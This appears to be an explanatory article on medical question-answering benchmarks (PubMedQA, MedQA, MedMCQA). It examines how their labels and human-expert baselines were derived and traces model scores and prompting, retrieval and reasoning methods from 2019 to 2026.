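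The rule for "no" can also mislead when a study's results are inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 40 untreated patients develop a complication, and 6 of 40 treated patients do. The rates are 25% and 15%, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of no treatment to 27 points in favour of treatment. The treatment could be useless or very effective, but under the rule the study's label is "no".

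### The three subsets

A thousand items were enough to test a neural network in 2019 but too few to train one, so Jin and colleagues added two much larger collections.

| Subset | Items | Where the labels come from | Yes / no / maybe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | Two annotators | 55.2 / 33.8 / 11.0 |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | None supplied | Unknown |
| Artificial | 211,300 | A grammatical rule | 92.8 / 7.2 / 0 |

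The unlabelled items are the remaining articles that have a question as their title and a structured abstract. A simple filter removed titles that begin with a word such as "what" or "which", or that ask the reader to choose between several things. In more than 93% of cases, the filter's result matched an annotator's judgement of whether the title could be answered with "yes", "no" or "maybe".

For the artificial items, the team selected articles whose titles state a finding and used a program to turn each title into a question. The program adds "Do" to the front of "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" and a question mark to the end, then labels the question "yes". If the title contains a negative, such as one stating that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" more of a certain injury, the program removes the negative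 and labels the question "no". Because titles that state a finding rarely phrase it negatively, 92.8% of these labels are "yes", and none are "maybe".

The official test set is a random half of the labelled items. Developers use the other half for ten-fold cross-validation, training on 450 items and checking the model on a different 50 each time. The testing software EvalScope instead lists 1,000 items in its PubMedQA test split, so a model trained on the official training half could be tested on items it was trained on. EvalScope's default summary score is also macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

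### With and without the conclusion

Jin and colleagues defined two settings for the items. In the reasoning-required setting, which is the official test, a model receives the question and the context and has to work out the answer from the study's results. In the reasoning-free setting, it receives the question and the conclusion, which usually states the answer outright.

The team's main model was BioBERT, the biomedical version of BERT. After training on the artificial items and then the labelled ones, it scored 66.9% when it read the context and 80.8% when it read the conclusion. Even with the conclusion, it missed almost a fifth of the items, so this easier setting was not trivial for the models of the time.

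### Training BioBERT in stages

With only the 450 labelled training items, BioBERT scored 57.3%, about two points better than a program that always answers "yes". The team raised this by training it on all three subsets in turn:

1. They trained BioBERT on 200,000 artificial items, with the question and context as input.
2. They trained a separate copy to answer from the conclusion, first on artificial items and then on labelled ones, and had it label the unlabelled items. They kept its most confident answers, choosing them so that the shares of "yes", "no" and "maybe" matched those in the labelled set.
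3. They trained the main model on these machine-labelled items, showing it the context and hiding the conclusion.
4. They finished with the 450 labelled items.

Items are easier to label when the conclusion is visible, so the second step uses a model that sees the conclusion to label training data for the harder task, in which the conclusion is hidden. Some of these labels will be wrong, and keeping only the most confident ones is meant to limit the errors.

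The team also gave the model a side task during training, which was to predict the words of the hidden conclusion. The quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss, was

L = L_QA + β × L_BoW

where L_QA measures the error on the label, β sets the weight of the side task, and L_BoW measures the error on the words:

L_BoW = −(1/N) × Σ [ bᵢ log b̂ᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − b̂ᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all N words in the vocabulary. For each word i, bᵢ is 1 if the word occurs in the conclusion and 0 if it does not, and b̂ᵢ is the model's predicted probability that it occurs. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words that occur and low probabilities to the rest, regardless of word order.

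The table gives BioBERT's results on the test items with this side task, in per cent.

| Training items | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "yes") | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Labelled only | 57.3 | 28.7 |
| Artificial, then labelled | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| Machine-labelled, then labelled | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| All three, mixed together | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| All three, in stages | 68.1 | 52.7 |

Extra training data of either kind added 9 or 10 points of accuracy, a large and convincing gain. The evidence for training in stages is weaker. Staged training beat mixing everything together by 1.4 points, or about 7 questions out of 500, and each score has a sampling margin of about 4 points. The side task added 0.4 points to the final model's accuracy, though it improved 28 of the 40 results compared.

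Adding the machine-labelled items to the artificial and labelled items raised accuracy by less than a point but macro-F1 by 6.5 points. A likely reason is that the artificial items contain no "maybe" labels and few "no" labels, so a model trained mainly on them learns little about either answer.

The best score, 68.1%, was 13 points above the majority baseline and 10 below the single annotator.

### What the researchers concluded and what is true

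A PubMedQA label records what one study found, and a later study may find something else. *Perioperative Rosuvastatin in Cardiac Surgery* (Zheng, Jayaram and colleagues, 2016) reported a trial that randomly assigned 1,922 heart-surgery patients to a statin or a placebo. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group, and acute kidney injury was more common with the statin. Random assignment matters because Sakamoto and colleagues retrospectively compared patients who were taking statins with patients who were not, and those two groups may have differed in other ways.

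The debate continued after the trial. In *STICS*, TCTMD's news report on the trial, a commentator suggested that the patients may have started the drug too close to surgery to benefit. Siskos and Tziomalos (2018), in *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients*, still concluded that statins before bypass surgery substantially reduce atrial fibrillation. *The Effect of Statins on Bleeding in Isolated Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, another retrospective study, with 627 patients, reached the same conclusion.

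"Yes" is still a correct label for the 2011 abstract, because the item asks what a reader should infer from that text, and the results in it support its conclusion. But a model would lose the point if it remembered the larger trial and answered "no", or if it objected to the lack of random assignment.

PubMedQA tests whether a model can read a study's reported results and identify the answer they support. Judging whether the study is believable is a later, separate skill called critical appraisal. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests that skill with questions about scientific articles, and compares models that have the full article, only the abstract, or neither. Scores fell by 5 to 15 points when models had no text.

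### The version without the abstract

Some researchers also remove the context and give the model only the question. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this to test retrieval. Its version, called PubMedQA\* (with an asterisk), uses the same 500 test questions and labels.

GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, scored 39.6% on PubMedQA questions without the abstract, compared with 75.2% on the official leaderboard, where models read the abstract. The prompts and perhaps the model versions differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

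A score of 39.6% is also well below the 55.2% for always answering "yes". The label rules may be part of the reason. A well-informed reader who sees only "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation?" might reasonably say "maybe", which is correct for just 11% of the labelled items. This explanation is a guess, because Xiong and colleagues do not break the answers down by label. They cite PMC-LLaMA, which scored 55.8% without any text, as an example of the benefit extra medical training can bring. But that score is only three questions better than always answering "yes", so it is very weak evidence of medical knowledge.

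With retrieval, GPT-4's score rose to 70.6%. Search is unusually helpful on this dataset because the question is normally the title of the article that answers it. The search program ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the questions, but a doctor's own question would rarely match a title so closely. The library also contains PubMed abstracts as published, apparently with their conclusions, so a successful search can give the model the sentence left out of the original test.

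Scores then depend largely on which texts the model can search. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 67.2% when it could search PubMed, 36.0% with no search, and 30.4% when it could search only medical textbooks. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested five newer models on the same version. Without retrieval they scored between 38.4% and 53.6%, all below the majority baseline. With retrieval they could search textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, but not PubMed, and the best score was 59.2%. One of the five, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 38.4% here without retrieval but 77.5% on MedQA, so its low score is a poor measure of its general medical knowledge.

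Accuracy on other question sets also depends on the source text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions from systematic reviews. The model scored 60.3% with no text, 91.6% with the correct abstract and 58.1% with an unrelated one.

Scores from the two versions of PubMedQA therefore should not be ranked together, but people tend to drop the asterisk that marks the version without abstracts. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), a survey of leaderboards, lists Xiong and colleagues' version as plain "PubMedQA" alongside leaderboards that supply the abstract.

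Scores from systems that run their own searches are even harder to compare with the human score. *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) describes a program that writes its own PubMed queries, reads the results and answers with citations. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the program scored 78.32%, which the paper describes as slightly above human experts. But the human score of 78.0% came from an annotator who had one abstract with the conclusion removed. The program searches articles from the same years as the dataset, so it can find the source article with its conclusion intact. The paper also compares its result with 75.2% for GPT-4o alone, which it attributes to the leaderboard. The leaderboard lists that score for GPT-4 in an entry from March 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so some of the three-point improvement may come from the newer model.

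## Where the human-expert scores come from

Researchers report human-expert scores of 78.0% for PubMedQA, 87% for MedQA-USMLE and 90% for MedMCQA beside their models' results. They often include the passing scores too, which are 60% for MedQA-USMLE and 50% for MedMCQA. Liévin and colleagues collected all five figures in one table in 2022, and the same figures appear in later papers. None of them comes from a group of practising doctors answering the benchmark's questions.

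### 87% and 60% on MedQA

Jin and colleagues gave no human score for MedQA, since the best medical students get almost full marks while weaker ones fail. The 87% comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a different benchmark, MMLU, covering 57 subjects. One subject, Professional Medicine, consists of USMLE practice questions. To estimate expert accuracy, the team used the accuracy of real test-takers at the 95th percentile, which they put at "around 87%" for the USMLE. They gave no source for this number and did not say which Step or year it describes. The USMLE reports scaled scores, not percentages of correct answers, so the figure must involve some conversion or estimate. For exams without such data, they made what they call an educated guess.

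Liévin and colleagues' note on the 87% says "95th percentile" and cites Hendrycks and colleagues, so the trail ends there.

A candidate at the 95th percentile has done better than 95% of the people who took the exam. Most of those people are medical students or recent graduates, so the 87% is the score of an excellent exam candidate, who may have little experience as a doctor. It is also the lowest score in the top 5%, whose average would be higher.

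Human accuracy on a benchmark depends heavily on who takes the test. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU as a whole at 89.8%, while workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5%.

Liévin and colleagues applied the 87% to both MMLU's medical questions and MedQA, but MedQA seems harder. In their tests, Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on computer code as well as text, got 70.1% of MMLU's medical test questions right and 56.6% of MedQA's, with five solved examples in each prompt. If people also find MedQA harder, a candidate at the 95th percentile would score below 87% on it. However, one wrong option was deleted from each MedQA question, which would raise the candidate's score.

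The 60% passing score is better sourced. Liévin and colleagues cite the USMLE's own page on scores and describe 60% as roughly what a candidate needs to pass. But that threshold applies to the real examination, and MedQA's English questions come from preparation websites.

Interpreting claims from the time requires distinguishing passing scores from expert scores. Liévin and colleagues wrote in their abstract that Codex had reached human-level performance on all three benchmarks, with 60.2% on MedQA, 57.5% on MedMCQA and 78.2% on PubMedQA. By "human-level", they meant that Codex scored above the passing mark on MedQA and MedMCQA, with a margin of two or three questions on MedQA. On PubMedQA, it answered one more question correctly than a single annotator.

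Later papers often repeat the number without the explanation. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models interview simulated patients, gives the human expert score as 87% and credits Liévin and colleagues, but does not mention the 95th percentile. A reader has to follow two citations to learn that the figure describes exam candidates, and the second source gives no data for it.

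### 90% and 50% on MedMCQA

The 90% figure comes from one remark in the MedMCQA paper. Pal and colleagues write that "merit candidates of these exams score an average of 90% marks", and later call this human performance. They give no data or citation and do not define "merit candidate", which presumably means someone who ranked high enough to win a place.

That makes the figure partly circular, because it describes people chosen for their high scores. Their scores also include some luck, so the same people would probably average somewhat less on a second exam of equal difficulty.

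Marks are not the same as accuracy, either. Under NEET PG's current rules, a right answer earns four marks and a wrong one costs one mark. For a candidate who answers every question with accuracy a (written as a fraction), the share of the available marks is

marks = a − (1 − a) / 4

A candidate with 90% of the marks has therefore answered 92% of the questions correctly. The gap is wider at lower scores, where 50% of the marks corresponds to 60% accuracy. Benchmark scores include no penalty for wrong answers, so even an accurate figure for marks would need converting before it could be compared with a model's accuracy.

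The 50% passing score has even less support. Pal and colleagues give no pass mark. Liévin and colleagues cite two Indian education websites, one for each exam. Judging by its address, the page they cite for the AIIMS questions is about admission to the undergraduate medical degree, whereas MedMCQA's test questions come from the postgraduate exam. The other page covers NEET PG, where candidates in the general category qualify by reaching the 50th percentile. A percentile ranks candidates against each other, so the 50th can correspond to almost any share of correct answers. The 50% figure may come from mistaking this percentile for a percentage score, though Liévin and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at it.

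No candidate sat the MedMCQA test as it now exists, because it pools questions from many years of exam papers. It also has a large share of dental questions. A doctor taking a postgraduate medical entrance exam would be unlikely to see so many, and would probably do worse on them than on the rest.

### 78% on PubMedQA

Of the five figures, only PubMedQA's 78.0% comes from a person answering the benchmark's own items. That person was the annotator who did not see the conclusions, and the score is the share of the 500 test items on which their first label matched the final answer key. The annotator who could see the conclusions scored 90.4%. Macro-F1 was 72.2 for the annotator without the conclusions and 84.2 for the one with them.

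Jin and colleagues call both scores lower bounds on human performance. They had the resources to test only single annotators, and they cite evidence from another question-answering dataset that several annotators combined do significantly better than one.

But this annotator also helped to set the answer key, which may have raised the score. The published percentages show by how much, within limits:

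1. The annotator without the conclusion matched the key on 390 of the 500 items and missed 110. The annotator with the conclusion matched it on 452 and missed 48.
2. When the two chose the same label, it became the key and both counted as right. Every miss therefore comes from an item on which they first disagreed.
3. If each disagreement ended with one of the two original labels, there were 110 + 48 = 158 disagreements. The annotators then agreed at first on 342 items, or 68.4%.
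4. Some disagreements may have ended with a third label, such as "maybe" after a "yes" and a "no". In that case there were fewer disagreements, and the initial agreement was somewhere between 68.4% and 78.0%.

If the key had been the labels of the annotator who read the conclusion, the other annotator would have scored between 68.4% and 78.0%. Discussion settled up to 48 items in favour of the annotator who had not seen the conclusion. Many of those decisions may well have been right, because the annotator who read it could make mistakes too, but a model's answers play no part in settling the key.

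### From "above the expert score" to "better than experts"

Many readers go straight from a model's score and a human-expert score to the conclusion that the model outperforms doctors. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's accuracy on the benchmark is S.
2. Medical experts' accuracy on the same items is X.
3. The model and the experts worked under comparable conditions.
4. S is higher than X by more than chance can explain.

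If all four are true, the model answers these items more accurately than experts do, but showing that it is better at medicine would take further argument.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models and compared the best result on each benchmark with the usual human-expert score. This comparison is more careful than most. The MedMCQA result is based on 1,000 questions from the development set.

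| Benchmark | Human-expert score (%) | Best model (%), with 95% interval | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 87.0 | 94.7 (93.3 to 95.8) | +7.7 |
| PubMedQA | 78.0 | 81.6 (78.0 to 84.8) | +3.6 |
| MedMCQA | 90.0 | 83.8 (81.4 to 86.0) | −6.2 |

They conclude that expert-level performance is firmly established on MedQA, marginal on PubMedQA and false on MedMCQA.

Their intervals include the sampling error in the model's score but not in the human score. On PubMedQA, where the annotator scored 78.0%, the model's lead could easily be luck once both errors are counted.

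The 81.6% is also the highest of 14 results, so luck may have raised it. Of the other 13 models, four beat the annotator, one tied and eight scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, scored only 67.5% on MedQA but 77.8% here, one question short of the annotator, which suggests that the annotator's 78% is not a very demanding standard.

The second premise has the most serious problems. The three figures are based on strong exam candidates in the United States, successful exam candidates in India, and one medical degree candidate. Only the medical degree candidate answered questions from the benchmark itself.

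It is also unclear who would count as an expert on a test as broad as MedQA. A cardiologist twenty years out of medical school may have forgotten biochemistry that a student revised last month, and could well score below 87% on the whole set, but would probably do much better on the heart questions. A panel of specialists, each answering the questions in their own field, might beat both the student and the cardiologist. "Expert accuracy" could mean any of these scores, and they might differ from each other by more than the model's score differs from 87%.

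Nananukul and Kejriwal also average the three human scores, weighted by the number of questions, into a single reference of 86.5%, which they use to judge which models reach expert performance overall. This reference combines a US percentile, an undocumented Indian average and one annotator's result, so no person or group earned that score.

Candidates in licensing and entrance exams have a time limit and no reference works. The models in this comparison also had no reference works, but they had no time limit. Doctors at work can usually look things up or ask a colleague. More time and access to references would probably raise human scores, but none of the three figures shows by how much.

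### When a rough figure is good enough

An inexact human score can still support a conclusion if the model's lead is large enough. On MedQA, the best model leads the human score by almost eight points, so it would still be ahead if the human score were a few points too low.

The deleted option could not account for that much. Take a candidate who gets 87% of five-option questions right. Removing one of the four wrong options can help only with the 13% that the candidate gets wrong, and only when it removes the option the candidate would have chosen. That happens one time in four. Even if the candidate then always moved to the right answer, the gain would be

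13% × 1/4 = 3.25 points

which gives about 90.3%. The interval for the best model begins at 93.3%.

The 87% is also meant to be the score of someone who beat 95% of other candidates, so a typical candidate would score lower. If Hendrycks and colleagues' number is even roughly right, the best models answer MedQA questions more accurately than the great majority of people who take the USMLE would. This conclusion would be wrong mainly if MedQA's questions were much easier than real ones. Codex's results suggest they are harder, at least compared with MMLU's practice questions. The conclusion applies only to exam candidates and is little evidence about specialists in their own fields.

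The same reply does not work for PubMedQA, where the models' lead is small and the human figure comes from one person. On MedMCQA, the best model is 6.2 points below the human figure of 90%, but no data support that figure, so the gap is poor evidence that doctors are still ahead. If strong candidates would score 82% on these items, including the dental questions, the best model has already passed them.

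### Doctors answering the same questions

A direct comparison would have doctors answer the benchmark's questions. Doctors and other experts have often taken part in research on these benchmarks, but mostly to check or rate material, which doesn't produce an accuracy score for doctors. Those who worked with the MedQA team checked textbooks and search results. A doctor on Liévin and colleagues' team looked for errors in 50 of InstructGPT's chains of reasoning. Schmidgall and colleagues had three clinicians rate simulated consultations from 1 to 10 for realism and empathy. An independent expert reviewed 50 verdicts from Nananukul and Kejriwal's automatic grader and agreed with 49.

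A useful comparison of doctors and models on MedQA would not need all 1,273 questions. If doctors' true average were 87% and the best model's 94.7%, a 300-question test would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points on the difference, small enough to detect the 7.7-point gap. Recruiting enough doctors would be harder, because their scores vary and one doctor's score is a poor guide to the others'. The researchers would also have to report each doctor's specialty and experience, and whether the doctors could use reference works.

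Examination boards already hold results from human candidates. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) compares models with final-year students and graduates who took Polish medical examinations. It uses 33,929 results from the LEK, the final examination for doctors, and 4,366 from its dental counterpart, the LDEK. Because the researchers had the full distribution of scores, they could say where a model would rank among the candidates, not only whether it exceeded a single score.

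They concluded that the models performed about as well as a typical medical student, and noticeably worse on the dental exam. On the specialist exams, even the best model scored below the median candidate in more than 30% of specialties. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rankings are out of date, but the method would work equally well with current models. It depends on how many people took each exam, and the comparison group in one specialty had only nine candidates.

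## How model scores rose from 2019 to 2026

The best model of 2020 got 36.7% of MedQA's English test items right, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.9% in October 2026. PubMedQA scores rose from 68.1% in 2019 to about 82% in 2023 and have stayed there. MedMCQA falls between the other two benchmarks.

Most of the rise came from new models and the rest from new ways of prompting them. With five solved examples in the prompt, Codex scored 56.6% on MedQA in 2022 and GPT-4 scored 81.4% in 2023, a gain of about 25 points. Elaborate prompting and voting typically added 4 to 9 points to a given model's score.

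### Fine-tuned models, 2019 to 2022

For the first few years, researchers improved BERT-type models mainly by changing their pretraining text. BioLinkBERT, released in 2022, was pretrained on pairs of PubMed abstracts in which one cites the other, so it could learn connections between documents. Liévin and colleagues list its scores as 44.6% on MedQA and 72.2% on PubMedQA.

Larger specialised models that generate text came next. By the end of 2022, PubMedGPT had scored 50.3% on MedQA, Galactica 52.9% on the MedMCQA development items, and BioGPT 78.2% on PubMedQA. All three were trained mostly on biomedical or scientific text. A larger version of BioGPT soon scored 81.0% on PubMedQA, about as high as the best models of 2026.

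Retrieval, which had been central to the first MedQA and MedMCQA experiments, became less important. Adding Wikipedia passages raised InstructGPT's MedQA score from 46.0% to only 47.3%. The model had already learned much of the information the search could find, and the passages were often irrelevant.

### Larger models and a vote over 100 answers

Liévin and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on MedQA, including InstructGPT and Codex, neither of which had been fine-tuned on the benchmarks. A small model scored 27.9%, barely above guessing. The largest model without training on human preferences scored 40.2%, InstructGPT 47.1% and Codex 52.9%. Codex outscored the best fine-tuned model at the time without being shown any solved MedQA questions.

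The team then gave Codex more attempts at each question:

1. They put five solved questions in the prompt, each with a written explanation.
2. Codex wrote 100 separate chains of reasoning for the new question, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the chains differed.
3. A program counted how many chains ended in each letter and took the most common one.

The share of votes for an option also serves as an estimate of the model's confidence in it:

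p(option) ≈ (number of chains that chose the option) / k

where k is the number of chains, here 100.

Suppose the 100 chains for one question give A 33 votes, B 18, C 41 and D 8. The program answers C, with an estimated confidence of 41%. If C is correct, voting earns the point, whereas a randomly chosen chain would earn it only 41% of the time. If A is correct, voting misses the point, which a randomly chosen chain would earn 33% of the time.

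Voting therefore helps when the right answer is usually the most common one, even if it rarely gets more than half the votes. Imagine a test with two kinds of question. On 60% of them, half the chains choose the right answer and 30% choose its nearest rival. On the other 40%, a tempting wrong option attracts half the chains and the right answer only a quarter. The average accuracy of a single chain is

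(0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 25%) = 40%

With 100 votes, the right answer wins about 99% of the time on the first kind and almost never on the second, so accuracy rises to about 59%. Voting removes random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

Codex gained much less than this in practice. It scored 60.2% on MedQA and 78.2% on PubMedQA. The final version of the paper reports MedMCQA scores of 59.7% on the development set and 62.7% on the test set, while an earlier version reported 57.5%. Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta released in 2023, scored 62.5% on MedQA with 50 votes per question.

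### Medical tuning: Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Google adapted PaLM, a large general model, to medicine. Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 67.6% on MedQA, 57.6% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA in December 2022. Google then produced Med-PaLM by instruction prompt-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed before each prompt. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, so the tuning did not raise the score. The tuning was meant to make long answers to patients' questions safer and more complete, and physicians rated those answers higher than Flan-PaLM's.

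Med-PaLM 2 followed in 2023, built on a newer general model and given much more medical training. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that MedQA and MedMCQA each supplied 37.5% of the training mixture, and 64 examples of consumer health questions supplied the remaining quarter. MedMCQA has 18 times as many training items as MedQA, so the model was trained on each MedQA item about 18 times as often as each MedMCQA item. The mixture contained nothing from PubMedQA.

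The team also extended majority vote into a method they call ensemble refinement:

1. The model writes 11 chains of reasoning, each with an answer.
2. It receives the question again together with all 11 chains, and writes a new explanation and answer.
3. It repeats the second step 33 times, and the most common of those answers wins.

A plain vote counts only the answer letters, not the reasoning behind them. In ensemble refinement, the model can use a laboratory result that only one of its 11 chains included. Ensemble refinement needs 44 responses per question. The table shows each method's score with the same trained model, in per cent.

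| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 79.7 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| Chain-of-thought with 11 votes | 83.7 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Ensemble refinement | 85.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 |

Reasoning and voting added almost six points on MedQA, where most questions require several steps. They added one point on MedMCQA, where many questions test a single fact, and lowered the PubMedQA score. After the team rewrote the PubMedQA prompt using the development items, the model scored 79.8% with a single answer and 81.8% with a vote among 11 answers.

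The main Med-PaLM 2 model scored 85.4% on MedQA. The 86.5% that people quote comes from a separate variant fine-tuned only on MedQA.

### GPT-4 without medical tuning

GPT-4, which OpenAI had not tuned for medicine, appeared in the same month as the first Med-PaLM 2 results. Given five solved examples, it scored 81.4% on MedQA, 72.4% on MedMCQA and 75.2% on PubMedQA. With the same prompting, Med-PaLM 2 scored slightly lower on MedQA, at 79.7%, even though its training included thousands of MedQA questions.

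The often-quoted MedQA score of 86.1% comes from GPT-4-base, an unreleased version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. It also scored 73.7% on MedMCQA and 80.4% on PubMedQA. Singhal and colleagues point out that the released version did worse on these tests. Later tables, including the one by Liévin and colleagues, list the 86.1% under "GPT-4", which overstates the released version's score with the same prompt by almost five points.

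These results are good evidence that a strong general model could match a medically tuned one. They are weaker evidence about the effect of tuning, since the two companies' models differed in many other ways and the comparison includes no untuned version of Med-PaLM 2. More recently, Warner and colleagues found that medical models generally beat the general models they were built on. *Sage-Med* (2026), which introduces a medical model that reads both images and text, compares 22 such models with 29 general ones. The general models averaged higher on 43 of 45 benchmarks. Medical tuning seems to improve a given model, but usually by less than moving to the next generation of general models does.

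### Medprompt

In November 2023 a Microsoft team raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2% without changing the model. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, Medprompt, which combines examples chosen to resemble the question, reasoning that GPT-4 writes itself, and a vote among the answers it gives when the options are shuffled.

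Preparation happens once, on the benchmark's training items:

1. A separate program converts each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each training question.
3. If the answer matches the key, the system stores the question, the reasoning and the embedding. If not, it discards them.

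Each test question then goes through these steps:

1. The system computes the question's embedding and finds the five stored questions closest to it.
2. It puts those five in the prompt, with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question.
3. It shuffles the test question's answer options and asks GPT-4 to reason and choose. It does this five times, with a different order each time.
4. It translates the chosen letters back into the original options and takes the most common one.

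In ordinary voting, the answer options stay in a fixed order, so a model that favours position A repeats that bias in every vote. Shuffling puts a different option in position A in most rounds, which spreads the bias over several options, while votes based on knowledge still go to the same one.

Medprompt reached 79.1% on MedMCQA and 82.0% on PubMedQA, about seven points higher on each benchmark than GPT-4 with five fixed examples. The gain on MedMCQA is much larger than the one Med-PaLM 2 got from reasoning and voting, likely because of how Medprompt chooses its examples. It picks the five nearest from MedMCQA's large training set, and because the Indian examinations tend to repeat questions, these will sometimes test the same fact as the question being answered. MedQA's random split has a similar effect. Medprompt needs no fine-tuning, but it depends on thousands of solved questions from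 the same source as the test.

### Med-Gemini and web search

Google's Med-Gemini brought retrieval back in 2024, using it only when the model seemed unsure. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, report 91.1% on MedQA. The model first writes several chains of reasoning, and the system measures how far their answers disagree, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(option) × log₂ p(option)

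p(option) is the option's share of the votes. H is 0 when every chain gives the same answer and 2 when the votes are split evenly among four options. The invented vote above, with shares of 33%, 18%, 41% and 8%, has an H of about 1.8, while a vote split 95% to 5% has an H of about 0.3.

If H is above a set threshold, the model writes search queries to resolve the disagreement, a web search engine runs them, and the model answers again with the results in its prompt. This cycle can repeat. The system skips the search on easy questions to avoid distracting the model with unnecessary passages.

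Google also trained the model to use search results. It had the model answer training questions with and without them, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. The score is less than a point above Medprompt's, or about 11 questions, so it does not show that search beats careful prompting. The comparison is also uneven because the open web contains many of the websites the MedQA questions came from.

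### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before every answer without being asked. The full o1 followed in December. On Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), o1-preview scored 93.0% and o1 scored 96.5%, compared with 88.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI has not published o1's full training method, but other developers have described how they train models of this kind. *Sage-Med* uses a common technique called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward r, for instance 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

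Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training shifts the model towards the kind of reasoning that worked. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. *Sage-Med* therefore favoured questions that its model answered correctly only some of the time.

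This training made much of the earlier prompting unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview with a plain prompt beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, and that adding solved examples made o1-preview perform worse.

Several later models can run with reasoning on or off, and comparing the two settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two different models. On the Vals AI leaderboard, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 93.2% to 95.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 from 89.5% to 93.9% and Grok 4 Fast from 75.4% to 92.1%. It made almost no difference to the September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash (91.4% without, 91.2% with). In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Kimi K2.5 scored 85.0% with reasoning disabled and 94.5% with it enabled.

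Reasoning beyond that seems to matter much less. In the same comparison, moving from low to high effort changed three models' MedQA scores by +1.0, −0.9 and +1.3 points, none clearly distinguishable from chance.

The leaderboard has its own limits. It uses 2,000 randomly chosen MedQA questions, more than the test set contains, along with versions of the questions that add racial stereotypes to the case. Some of its low scores also reflect the set-up more than the model. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, is listed at 43.3% but scored 83.8% and 89.9% in two other comparisons.

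### Fourteen models in September 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal provide recent scores for all three benchmarks under the same conditions. They tested fourteen models on 3,076 items: all 1,273 MedQA test items, 1,000 MedMCQA development items, the 500 PubMedQA test items and 303 items from MedBullets, a newer set of USMLE-style cases. Every model received the same prompt and gave one answer per item, with the randomness setting at zero.

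The comparison includes a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, plus two models of known size. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | June 2026 | Undisclosed | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | Undisclosed | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
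| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 | 94.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 27 | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | February 2026 | 35 | 91.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | March 2026 | 9 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 117 | 90.6 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 | 89.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
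| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | May 2025 | 4 | 85.6 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 21 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Ministral 8B | December 2025 | 8 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 |

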